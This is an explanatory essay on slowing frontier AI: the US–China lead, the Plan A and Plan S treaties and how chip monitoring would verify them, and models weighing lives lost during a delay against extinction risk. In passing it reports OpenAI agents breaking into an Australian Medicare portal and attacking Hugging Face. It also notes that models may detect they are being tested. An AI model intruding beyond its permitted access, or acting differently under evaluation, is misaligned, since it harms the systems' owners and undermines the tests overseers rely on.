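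Both motives are surely present, and a yes-or-no ballot cannot distinguish between them. Pollsters could separate them by asking the same residents about two identical buildings, one for AI and one for storing hospital records, with all the costs to the town covered. Residents who rejected only the AI building would be objecting to AI. If people accepted both buildings, better electricity contracts would resolve most of the opposition.

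Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. How politicians respond depends partly on why they think voters want those rules. A governor who thinks voters are angry about electricity bills can make the companies pay for power lines, but AI will then advance about as fast as before. A governor who thinks voters are afraid of AI has a reason to copy SB 27.

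Local voters can also slow AI development without meaning to. Towns have legal power over what gets built, and a company that cannot find sites will eventually run short of compute. One refusal usually sends the company to another town, so a great many towns would have to refuse before the national supply of compute was affected. Even then the effect would come late, because the data centres that will train next year's models are mostly built or under construction.

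## Could the United States and China slow down together and check each other?

An American limit on AI research would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In September, President Trump gave this as his reason for rejecting a slowdown. TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier* reports that he said the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The risk to the United States of slowing down depends on the size of its lead, and the two usual measures of that lead give very different results.

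### Three months, or nine to one

China's best models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can test them against American ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a company offered a closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level 93 days earlier.

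That gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows every day until the next Chinese release. Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so the true American lead is probably longer.

Other tests give different figures. A Mozilla report put the gap at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. When Kimi launched in October, only one model beat it on the index cited in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because every benchmark suits the models of its own time.

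The American lead in compute is much larger. Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a study for the research group Forethought. Compute affects how fast each country can improve on its current model scores and how many copies of a model it can run.

The two measures therefore suggest different limits on an American slowdown. If the lead is three months, the United States could stop for three months before China caught up. The American advantage in compute would allow a much longer slowdown. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. The company could give up about 70% of its research compute and still match its rival's speed, because it would have about as much compute left as its rival.

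The AI Futures Project's proposed 15% research cap would go slightly further, cutting research compute by 77% at an American company that now uses 64% of its chips for research. If its Chinese rival kept using 64%, the American company would do research at about 91% of the rival's speed and take more than two and a half years to lose a three-month lead.

If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast, as this calculation implies, their lead should have been growing. But recent Chinese flagship models were closer to the frontier when released than DeepSeek-R1 was, so Chinese developers must be making up for their shortage of chips somehow.

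### Copying, stealing and buying

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one likely reason the gap has narrowed. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason, but two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one of several.

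If the American official is right, an American slowdown would give China less of an advantage than it seems to. Chinese developers would also slow down because they would have weaker models to copy. If they rely mostly on their own research, they could catch up and keep advancing.

Theft of the newest model could erase the American lead, as measured in months, overnight. Parrack cites a 2024 RAND study which found that frontier companies were not on track to protect their models from a hostile state. A thief would still have far fewer chips to run the model on, so the American lead in compute would remain. Parrack thinks a slower pace would help protect the American lead by giving companies time to improve their security.

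Chip sales to China directly affect the American lead in compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is similar to the H100 but has more memory. Smugglers had probably already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. If China doubled its compute while the American total stayed the same, the American lead would fall from nine to one to 4.5 to one.

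Parrack also considers the possibility that China might pool its chips in one national project. If five American companies shared the nine units of compute equally, each would have 1.8 units against China's one. A single American company would then have much less room to slow down than the national total suggests.

### How far to slow down alone

Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which implies that without China's agreement, the United States should slow down by no more than its lead. If that lead is three months, it is too short for the extra year or two he wants for safety research, unless export controls and better security hold China back. The lead as measured by compute might be long enough.

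Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He therefore wants the early pause he favours to lead into talks on a joint slowdown. He would have the United States resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race. The United States would then go as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

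David Sacks, by contrast, said in July 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, that the United States had to win the AI race to remain the leading economic and military power. On this view, even a slowdown that left America slightly ahead would waste part of its advantage.

Companies that stand to profit from the race argument have helped spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China while winning large defence contracts. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Their financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. If a few months' lead could grow into a permanent one, Sacks would be right to worry, but there would be equal reason to worry about letting AI improve itself too quickly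 for anyone to control.

### What China has said

Amodei warned in his September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Beijing replied that this was fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that such talk and "malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Unsurprisingly, China disliked a plan designed to keep it in second place. But Guo objected to confrontation, and he did not say that China would refuse limits that applied equally to both countries.

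During his visit to Washington later that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). His statement commits China to very little, but it goes further than what Trump had said.

Chinese experts have gone further. Tsinghua University's security studies centre, CISS, wants the two countries to work together on AI and has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Some of that work was as basic as agreeing on what AI terms mean. In March 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, in Beijing. Their joint statement said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This rule is close to the limit on recursive self-improvement that American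 companies now discuss. However, the scientists who signed the statement cannot bind Chinese companies or the government.

### The September hotline

Trump and Xi agreed at their summit to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, with the next due by November. At meetings in New York, officials had already discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, and the one-page Chinese statement gave few details, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

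The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name is less ambitious than it sounds. The Chinese version is "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

A hotline could still prevent a serious misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal during the summer. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have mistaken it for an American attack. A quick explanation would help if someone in Washington knew what had happened, but OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

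The hotline doesn't limit what either country builds, but it resembles an early step in the path to a treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, sets out in its *Summary* (2026). The two countries would first open secure channels between senior officials, then tell each other about major training runs in advance. Next, they would test ways of checking each other together, and finally they would agree on binding limits.

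### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project published its preferred agreement, Plan A, in July 2026. It also regards MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, which it calls Plan S, as a good option. Under both plans, the United States and China would control AI chips together, but the plans differ in how the two countries would use that control.

| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 | Banned until people can build it safely, perhaps for decades |
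| New models | Companies in several countries build stronger ones slowly | No training above 10²⁴ operations, with exceptions for some specialised systems |
| Research | Companies reveal everything except model weights | States ban or monitor research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train |
| Chips | Licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may visit | Monitored sites for any cluster larger than 16 H100s |
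| Decisions | A joint American and Chinese regime | A council on which each country has a veto |

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then stop at about the level of a human genius for several years while researchers worked on alignment. Companies would then deploy millions of these systems. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with one of the plan's creators, write that economic growth would still roughly double every year.

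Plan S would keep today's models in use but stop companies from building better general ones. It would prohibit some training that companies did in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the permitted number of operations. Either country could leave with a year's notice, and the treaty's other members would use that year to try to prevent it from building superintelligence. If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a superintelligence project, the treaty would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on it.

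A secret project would be more tempting under Plan S, because even a modest one might eventually take the lead while everyone else had stopped. Under Plan A, the open projects would keep improving and have far more chips, so a small secret project would probably stay behind. But Plan A would also require governments to keep control of increasingly powerful AI for more than a decade.

### Five ways to check

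Neither government would trust the other's word, because a country can sign a treaty and secretly break it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. Both plans therefore combine several kinds of evidence, starting with records of where the chips went.

Inspectors could count new AI chips at a few factories and follow them to their data centres, because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that TSMC needs for them. For older chips, inspectors would compare what owners declared with several years of sales records. The AI Futures Project thinks the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips this way, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

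The missing 1.5% could still be many chips. For every ten million H100s in the world, 150,000 would be missing. In one data centre, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five hours.

**Power and satellites.** Such a data centre would be hard to hide. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 150,000 of them would use more than 100 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, the substation and the heat. A government might disguise the site as an aluminium smelter, which needs similar amounts of electricity, so Plan S would have inspectors visit smelters. Satellites could not detect sixteen chips, which use about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

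**Inspections.** Someone has to enter a suspicious building to see whether it contains AI chips. Plan S allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each one by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as a model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.

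**Checks on what chips compute.** Inspectors also need to know whether a data centre's chips are running existing models for customers or training a new one. Training usually requires chips to exchange much more data, so inspectors could connect them with cables that are fast enough for serving customers but too slow for training. They could also rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. In time, tamper-resistant parts on the chips could report what the chips are doing or switch them off. *An International Agreement* cites an estimate that strong versions of these parts would take two to five years to develop. Until checks are good enough, the treaty would require owners to turn off any chips that inspectors can't verify.

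This layer has become harder since MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, it seemed that existing models could not contribute much to AI research just by running, so inspectors mainly had to look for training. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Inspectors would now also need to tell whether a running model was being used to serve a customer or to design its successor, which slow cables wouldn't help them do.

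**Whistleblowers and interviews.** *An International Agreement* estimates that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, and that frontier development depends on a few hundred of them. Inspectors could interview these people and notice if several disappeared from public work at once. The treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a defector may take many years to come forward, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

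The table combines MIRI's judgement of what each method can find with how close it is to use.

| Method | Smallest cluster it can usually find | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | 16 H100s | Mostly for new chips, but smuggled chips leave gaps |
| Power and satellites | About 10,000 | Yes |
| Inspections | About 100 | The methods are, but no agreement gives inspectors access |
| Checks on what chips compute | Covers only chips already found | Cameras and slow cables are close; strong on-chip controls are probably years away |
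| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any size, if someone talks | Spies already do this, but no treaty protects their sources |

The two governments could therefore start with the largest sites. MIRI expects monitors to reach clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of more than 100 chips within 100 days. It doesn't expect monitors to reach the smallest covered clusters until the second year, though the treaty gives states only 120 days to find them all.

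### How long can 16 chips stay harmless?

Plan S lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, on the assumption that so few chips would need too long to train a dangerous model. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. In practice a training run might use 40% of that, so 16 chips would perform

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

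At this rate, they would need about 158 million seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes that the chips run at 50% of their maximum speed and use less precise arithmetic, which doubles that maximum.

Better algorithms shorten this time. The next table shows how long 16 chips would take to train a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁴ operations today, if algorithms keep improving threefold a year.

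| Run starts after | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 4 years | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

A cheater would do best to wait. A run started 18 months into the treaty would take just under a year and finish about two and a half years in, half the time the original calculation suggests. Soon after the fourth year, the run would need fewer than 10²² operations, the threshold at which Plan S requires people to report training.

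Governments could lower the limits to keep up with better algorithms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for states to meet at least once a year to review their threshold. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A sudden discovery could leave governments even less time. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, on its own cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

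Plan S's limits on research could delay this. If they slowed algorithmic progress to 1.3-fold a year, then after five years the 16 chips would still need about 16 months, instead of a week. But a few people can work on a new algorithm with ordinary computers, so these limits are the hardest part of the treaty to check. MIRI suggests tracking where former AI researchers work and placing American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Many researchers would find that intrusive, with some reason.

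MIRI's treaty limits rest on the assumption that dangerous AI will keep needing a great deal of compute, as it has so far. A commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thinks training a superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day. If so, no inspection system would find the training run.

### What each side would give up

Even with perfect verification, the two governments would still have to agree on who stays ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would appeal to China because it offers access to American algorithms and gives Chinese companies time to catch up. Washington would probably reject it for the same reasons. But an agreement that preserved a decisive American advantage would look like containment to Beijing.

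This is probably the best objection to both plans. *An International Agreement* lists the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback. But the part of that lead Plan A would most directly give away is the algorithms, which China can already copy or steal. American companies could share their methods and still have nine times the compute, if the agreement left the chips where they were. China would presumably ask for more chips in return for letting foreign auditors into its data centres, and Amodei and many members of Congress would resist giving it chips more strongly than sharing research.

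Without settling any of this, each government could register its own large data centres and fund research on checking what chips compute. Each could already use satellites to confirm much of the other's register. The monitoring that Plan A relies on would take one or two years to develop, even if work began at once.

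## Could a slowdown do more harm than good?

Even a slowdown that the United States and China could both verify would have downsides. About 170,000 people die every day, and better AI might save many of them. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

### Lives lost while waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks calls for a pause give too little weight to these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it would kill everyone was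 below 97%. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching, whereas a slowdown only postpones the launch. The harm from a year's delay is easier to estimate. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76%. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay would deprive 0.76% of them of an indefinitely long life, while extinction would deprive all of them of it. The delay would therefore do more good than harm if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

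A year of safety work would have to remove about 8% of the risk if the risk is 10%, and three-quarters of it if the risk is 1%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Break-even cut in extinction risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| AI prevents only half of all deaths | 0.38 |
| A 50% risk of extinction remains after the delay | 0.38 |
| A year's delay to AI holds back cures by only three months | 0.19 |
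| Each person AI saves gains 10 years, while extinction costs the average person 40 | 0.19 |
| Future people count too, ten for each person alive today | 0.07 |
| There is a 1% chance that the delay never ends | 1.8 |
| Life with AI is twice as good, and people discount the future by 3% a year | 2.2 |

Delaying AI by a year would delay cures by a year even if they took a decade to follow from the AI that finds them, so a long lag alone doesn't lower the threshold. The threshold falls if something other than AI determines when cures arrive. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe the argument that clinical trials are the bottleneck, and add that people should ask how to make trials faster.

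If AI could end death, a permanent ban would be as bad as extinction for people now alive, so even a small chance of a permanent ban matters a great deal. A temporary delay could become permanent if it kept being extended, and Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This is less likely if the delay has a fixed end date or if rivals could end it by catching up.

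Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], or no delay if the number in square brackets is 1 or less.

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which it falls. People die at a yearly rate of *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ afterwards. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, because people who died at that constant rate would live another 40 years on average. But most people die old, and the actual death rate is less than a third of 2.5%. The next table shows how much this difference matters when *p* is 20%.

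| Fall in risk each year | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% | Best delay at 0.76% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

An eleven-year wait is somewhat too long, because people now alive would age during it and die at a higher rate, but eight months is far too short. Waiting makes little sense if safety research is making no progress, and a short wait is enough if the research is progressing very well.

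Bostrom recommends moving quickly until people can build very capable AI, then pausing for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. This is milder than Häggström's criticism in *Full speed ahead* suggests, which calls Bostrom's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. If AI can automate AI research in 2027, as some forecasters expect, Bostrom's advice could soon favour a slowdown. He adds that old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from moving quickly, so giving them priority would make the best delay shorter.

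Bostrom says in his preface that he left out the analysis for people who care most about preventing extinction. For them, the main risk of waiting is that some other disaster destroys humanity first. Binder (2021) weighs that risk against the risk from AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and finds that accepting a few percent risk from AI could still be rational. People who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk from AI.

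### What extra wealth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept in return for getting richer. In one example, he assumes that using AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of human extinction. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk until that ratio reaches ten, which is the 10% gain divided by the 1% risk.

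The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less. How fast it rises depends on how much people value extra consumption:

- If each doubling of consumption brings the same extra satisfaction, the ratio is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today. It reaches ten when people are 55 times as rich, after 40 years and a one-in-three chance of extinction.
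- If each doubling brings half as much satisfaction as the last, the ratio is 7*c* − 1. It reaches ten when people are only 57% richer, after four and a half years and a 4% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk were 2%, the limit would be five. Life is already worth more than that, so people should stop at once in both cases.

Jones also considers a single gamble on AI. If each doubling of income brings half as much satisfaction as the last, people should accept at most a 5% chance of extinction for 10% growth, and only 7% for infinite wealth. If AI also halved the death rate, they should accept up to 29%, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra money.

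Giving future generations more weight can push that limit above 90%, since they would live longer too. But this compares using AI with never using it, and later generations could still live longer if AI arrived a few years late. Under the assumptions of Jones's second model, losing one year of the faster growth is as bad as about 0.7 percentage points of extinction risk if each doubling is worth as much as the last, and 0.2 points if each is worth half as much. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

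Slowing frontier AI by a year should also mean losing less than a year of AI's benefits, because people could do much more with existing models than they do now. Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall if companies use the freed-up people and chips to spread AI through the economy. That is plausible for office software, but treating some diseases may require a model that nobody has built yet.

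### A sudden jump afterwards

Chips and ideas could accumulate during a pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when it ends. If compute kept growing fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold during a two-year ban on training, the first training run afterwards could use the equivalent of 225 times as much compute as the last one before it. People would have had no chance to get used to the intermediate models or learn from their mistakes. In Bostrom's extreme case, the ban lasts until ordinary home computers can run superintelligence, at which point nobody can control it.

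Governments could lift the ban gradually. Effective compute usually grows about 15-fold a year. If governments let it grow 30-fold a year after the ban, developers would take about eight years to catch up, and effective compute would double only about a quarter faster than usual. Companies would also probably order fewer chips during a long ban, since they couldn't train new models on them.

Developing AI at full speed could also bring sudden jumps in capability. Anthropic's Mythos shocked governments in 2026 with its ability to find weaknesses in software. Fist and Khan cannot rule out that automated research will produce jumps of that size every week or even every day. A limit on automated research would spread those jumps out, so the objection is much stronger against a total ban that ends abruptly than against pacing.

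### Power in a few hands

Enforcing a slowdown could give governments dangerous powers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to go on tightening its rules. It might start with the largest developers, then restrict open-weight models, and eventually control what researchers publish and where they travel.

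They give the example of encryption. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If officials had succeeded, they would have made everyone less secure.

Bostrom adds that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it. Licensing could also protect large companies from competitors, regardless of why those companies support it.

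But fast progress also concentrates power. Fist and Khan observe that companies seem to use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress became four times as fast, a three-month head start would equal a year of progress at the old pace. A company that far ahead of the public could gain a large advantage in hacking or persuasion, and outsiders might not know.

How much power a slowdown gives governments depends on what they have to inspect. Enforcing a cap on research compute requires auditing the records of a handful of companies, while enforcing a treaty that covers clusters of 17 chips requires far more intrusive powers. Bostrom thinks the least risky kind of pause is a voluntary one by the leading company, lasting only until it loses its lead, because no government has to enforce it and it ends when a rival catches up. Because it depends on that lead, such a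 pause would probably last only a few months.

### Would people use the time well?

Companies could use a six-month pause to plan their next products while governments argue. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could overload safety researchers with paperwork. If a pause seemed pointless, people would also be less willing to accept another one later, when they might need it more.

Amodei, who thought researchers had too little to study in 2023, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Researchers and policy specialists have several uses in mind for the extra time:

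- **Finding causes.** METR's proposed experiments with training data, meant to trace why a model misbehaves, take a lot of compute, which a cap on capability research would free up.
- **Containing models.** Fist and Khan want better ways to monitor and control models that may not share their developers' goals.
- **Repairing software.** Companies could use new models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have models as good.
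- **Testing the real system.** Bostrom suggests raising a new model's capabilities slowly while researchers look for ways it could fail.

Some evidence suggests that safety work can produce results quickly. The models that Anthropic released in the months after Mythos 5 behaved much better in the company's tests, though they may have detected that they were being tested.

Bostrom expects safety to improve very quickly in the first weeks or months after researchers get access to the real system, then fairly quickly for about a year, and slowly after that. These stages are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a one-year pause once researchers have access would improve safety much more than the fifth year of a long pause.

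Time for testing can be valuable even if the system doesn't get any safer. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. A system with an 80% risk would pass five tests in a row about once in 3,000 attempts, while one with a 10% risk would pass them 59% of the time. Five tests would expose a very dangerous system, but they would not reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They would also be much less informative if the model detected that it was being tested.

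### Resilience instead of limits

Some critics of a slowdown think the effort should go into making society harder to damage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. If so, keeping AI under control would not require drastic policies.

The journalist Derek Thompson praised that essay, and in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asked what would follow if it was wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that attackers, unlike businesses, don't have to wait for organisations to change, so society needs better defences. But they thought restricting models would gain a few months at most. Restriction relies on a single barrier, and one discovery that makes training cheaper could break it.

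Resilience means being able to withstand harm and recover from it, whichever model caused it. When programmers built tools that found software flaws far faster than people could, defenders used them too, and companies paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't ban the tools. To guard against biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. They admit that governments have invested too little in such defences and that the American government is not very good at this kind of work.

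Their latest statement came in November 2026, when they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. They wrote that resilience "must become central" and criticised people who treat slowing AI capabilities as the main defence. But they also said that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

Resilience is worth building whether or not AI slows down, because somebody will eventually misuse any widely available model. But building it takes time. A hospital may need months to replace old software, and a country may need years to stockpile protective equipment. Fist and Khan also doubt that defenders can fix biological weaknesses in advance the way they can with software. A new model can help repair a web browser within days, but nobody can update the human immune system that way.

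The disagreement about recursive self-improvement is also smaller than it looks. In his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his view of AI holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He wasn't very worried about that possibility, and expert reviewers have rejected papers that AI agents wrote in his group's tests. But a limit on automated AI research would make such a break less likely, and so help keep AI a normal technology long enough to build the defences he and Kapoor want.

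### Slower now, faster later

Some people support pacing because they want rapid progress. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, explains how going too fast could backfire. Rapid deployment strains AI companies, uses chips they need for research, and frightens people. Workers rebelled when machines suddenly took over weaving, whereas farming changed more gradually, which gave people time to find other work.

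Fist and Khan fear that a public frightened by AI could push politicians into crude measures, such as the proposed ban on new data centres. Such measures would slow useful applications along with dangerous research. A two-year slowdown would make AI arrive sooner on average if it prevented a ten-year ban that had more than a 20% chance of happening.

Nobody knows how likely such a ban is, or whether pacing would prevent it. AI companies may frighten people further by warning that their own products need slowing down. Bostrom also worries that if the warnings go unheeded and no disaster follows, the public will stop listening to the people who gave them.

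If Leicht is right that resistance to AI grows as development speeds up, that resistance might also slow AI without anyone planning a slowdown. There is little sign of this at the frontier so far, since Anthropic's progress has sped up even as voters have turned against data centres.
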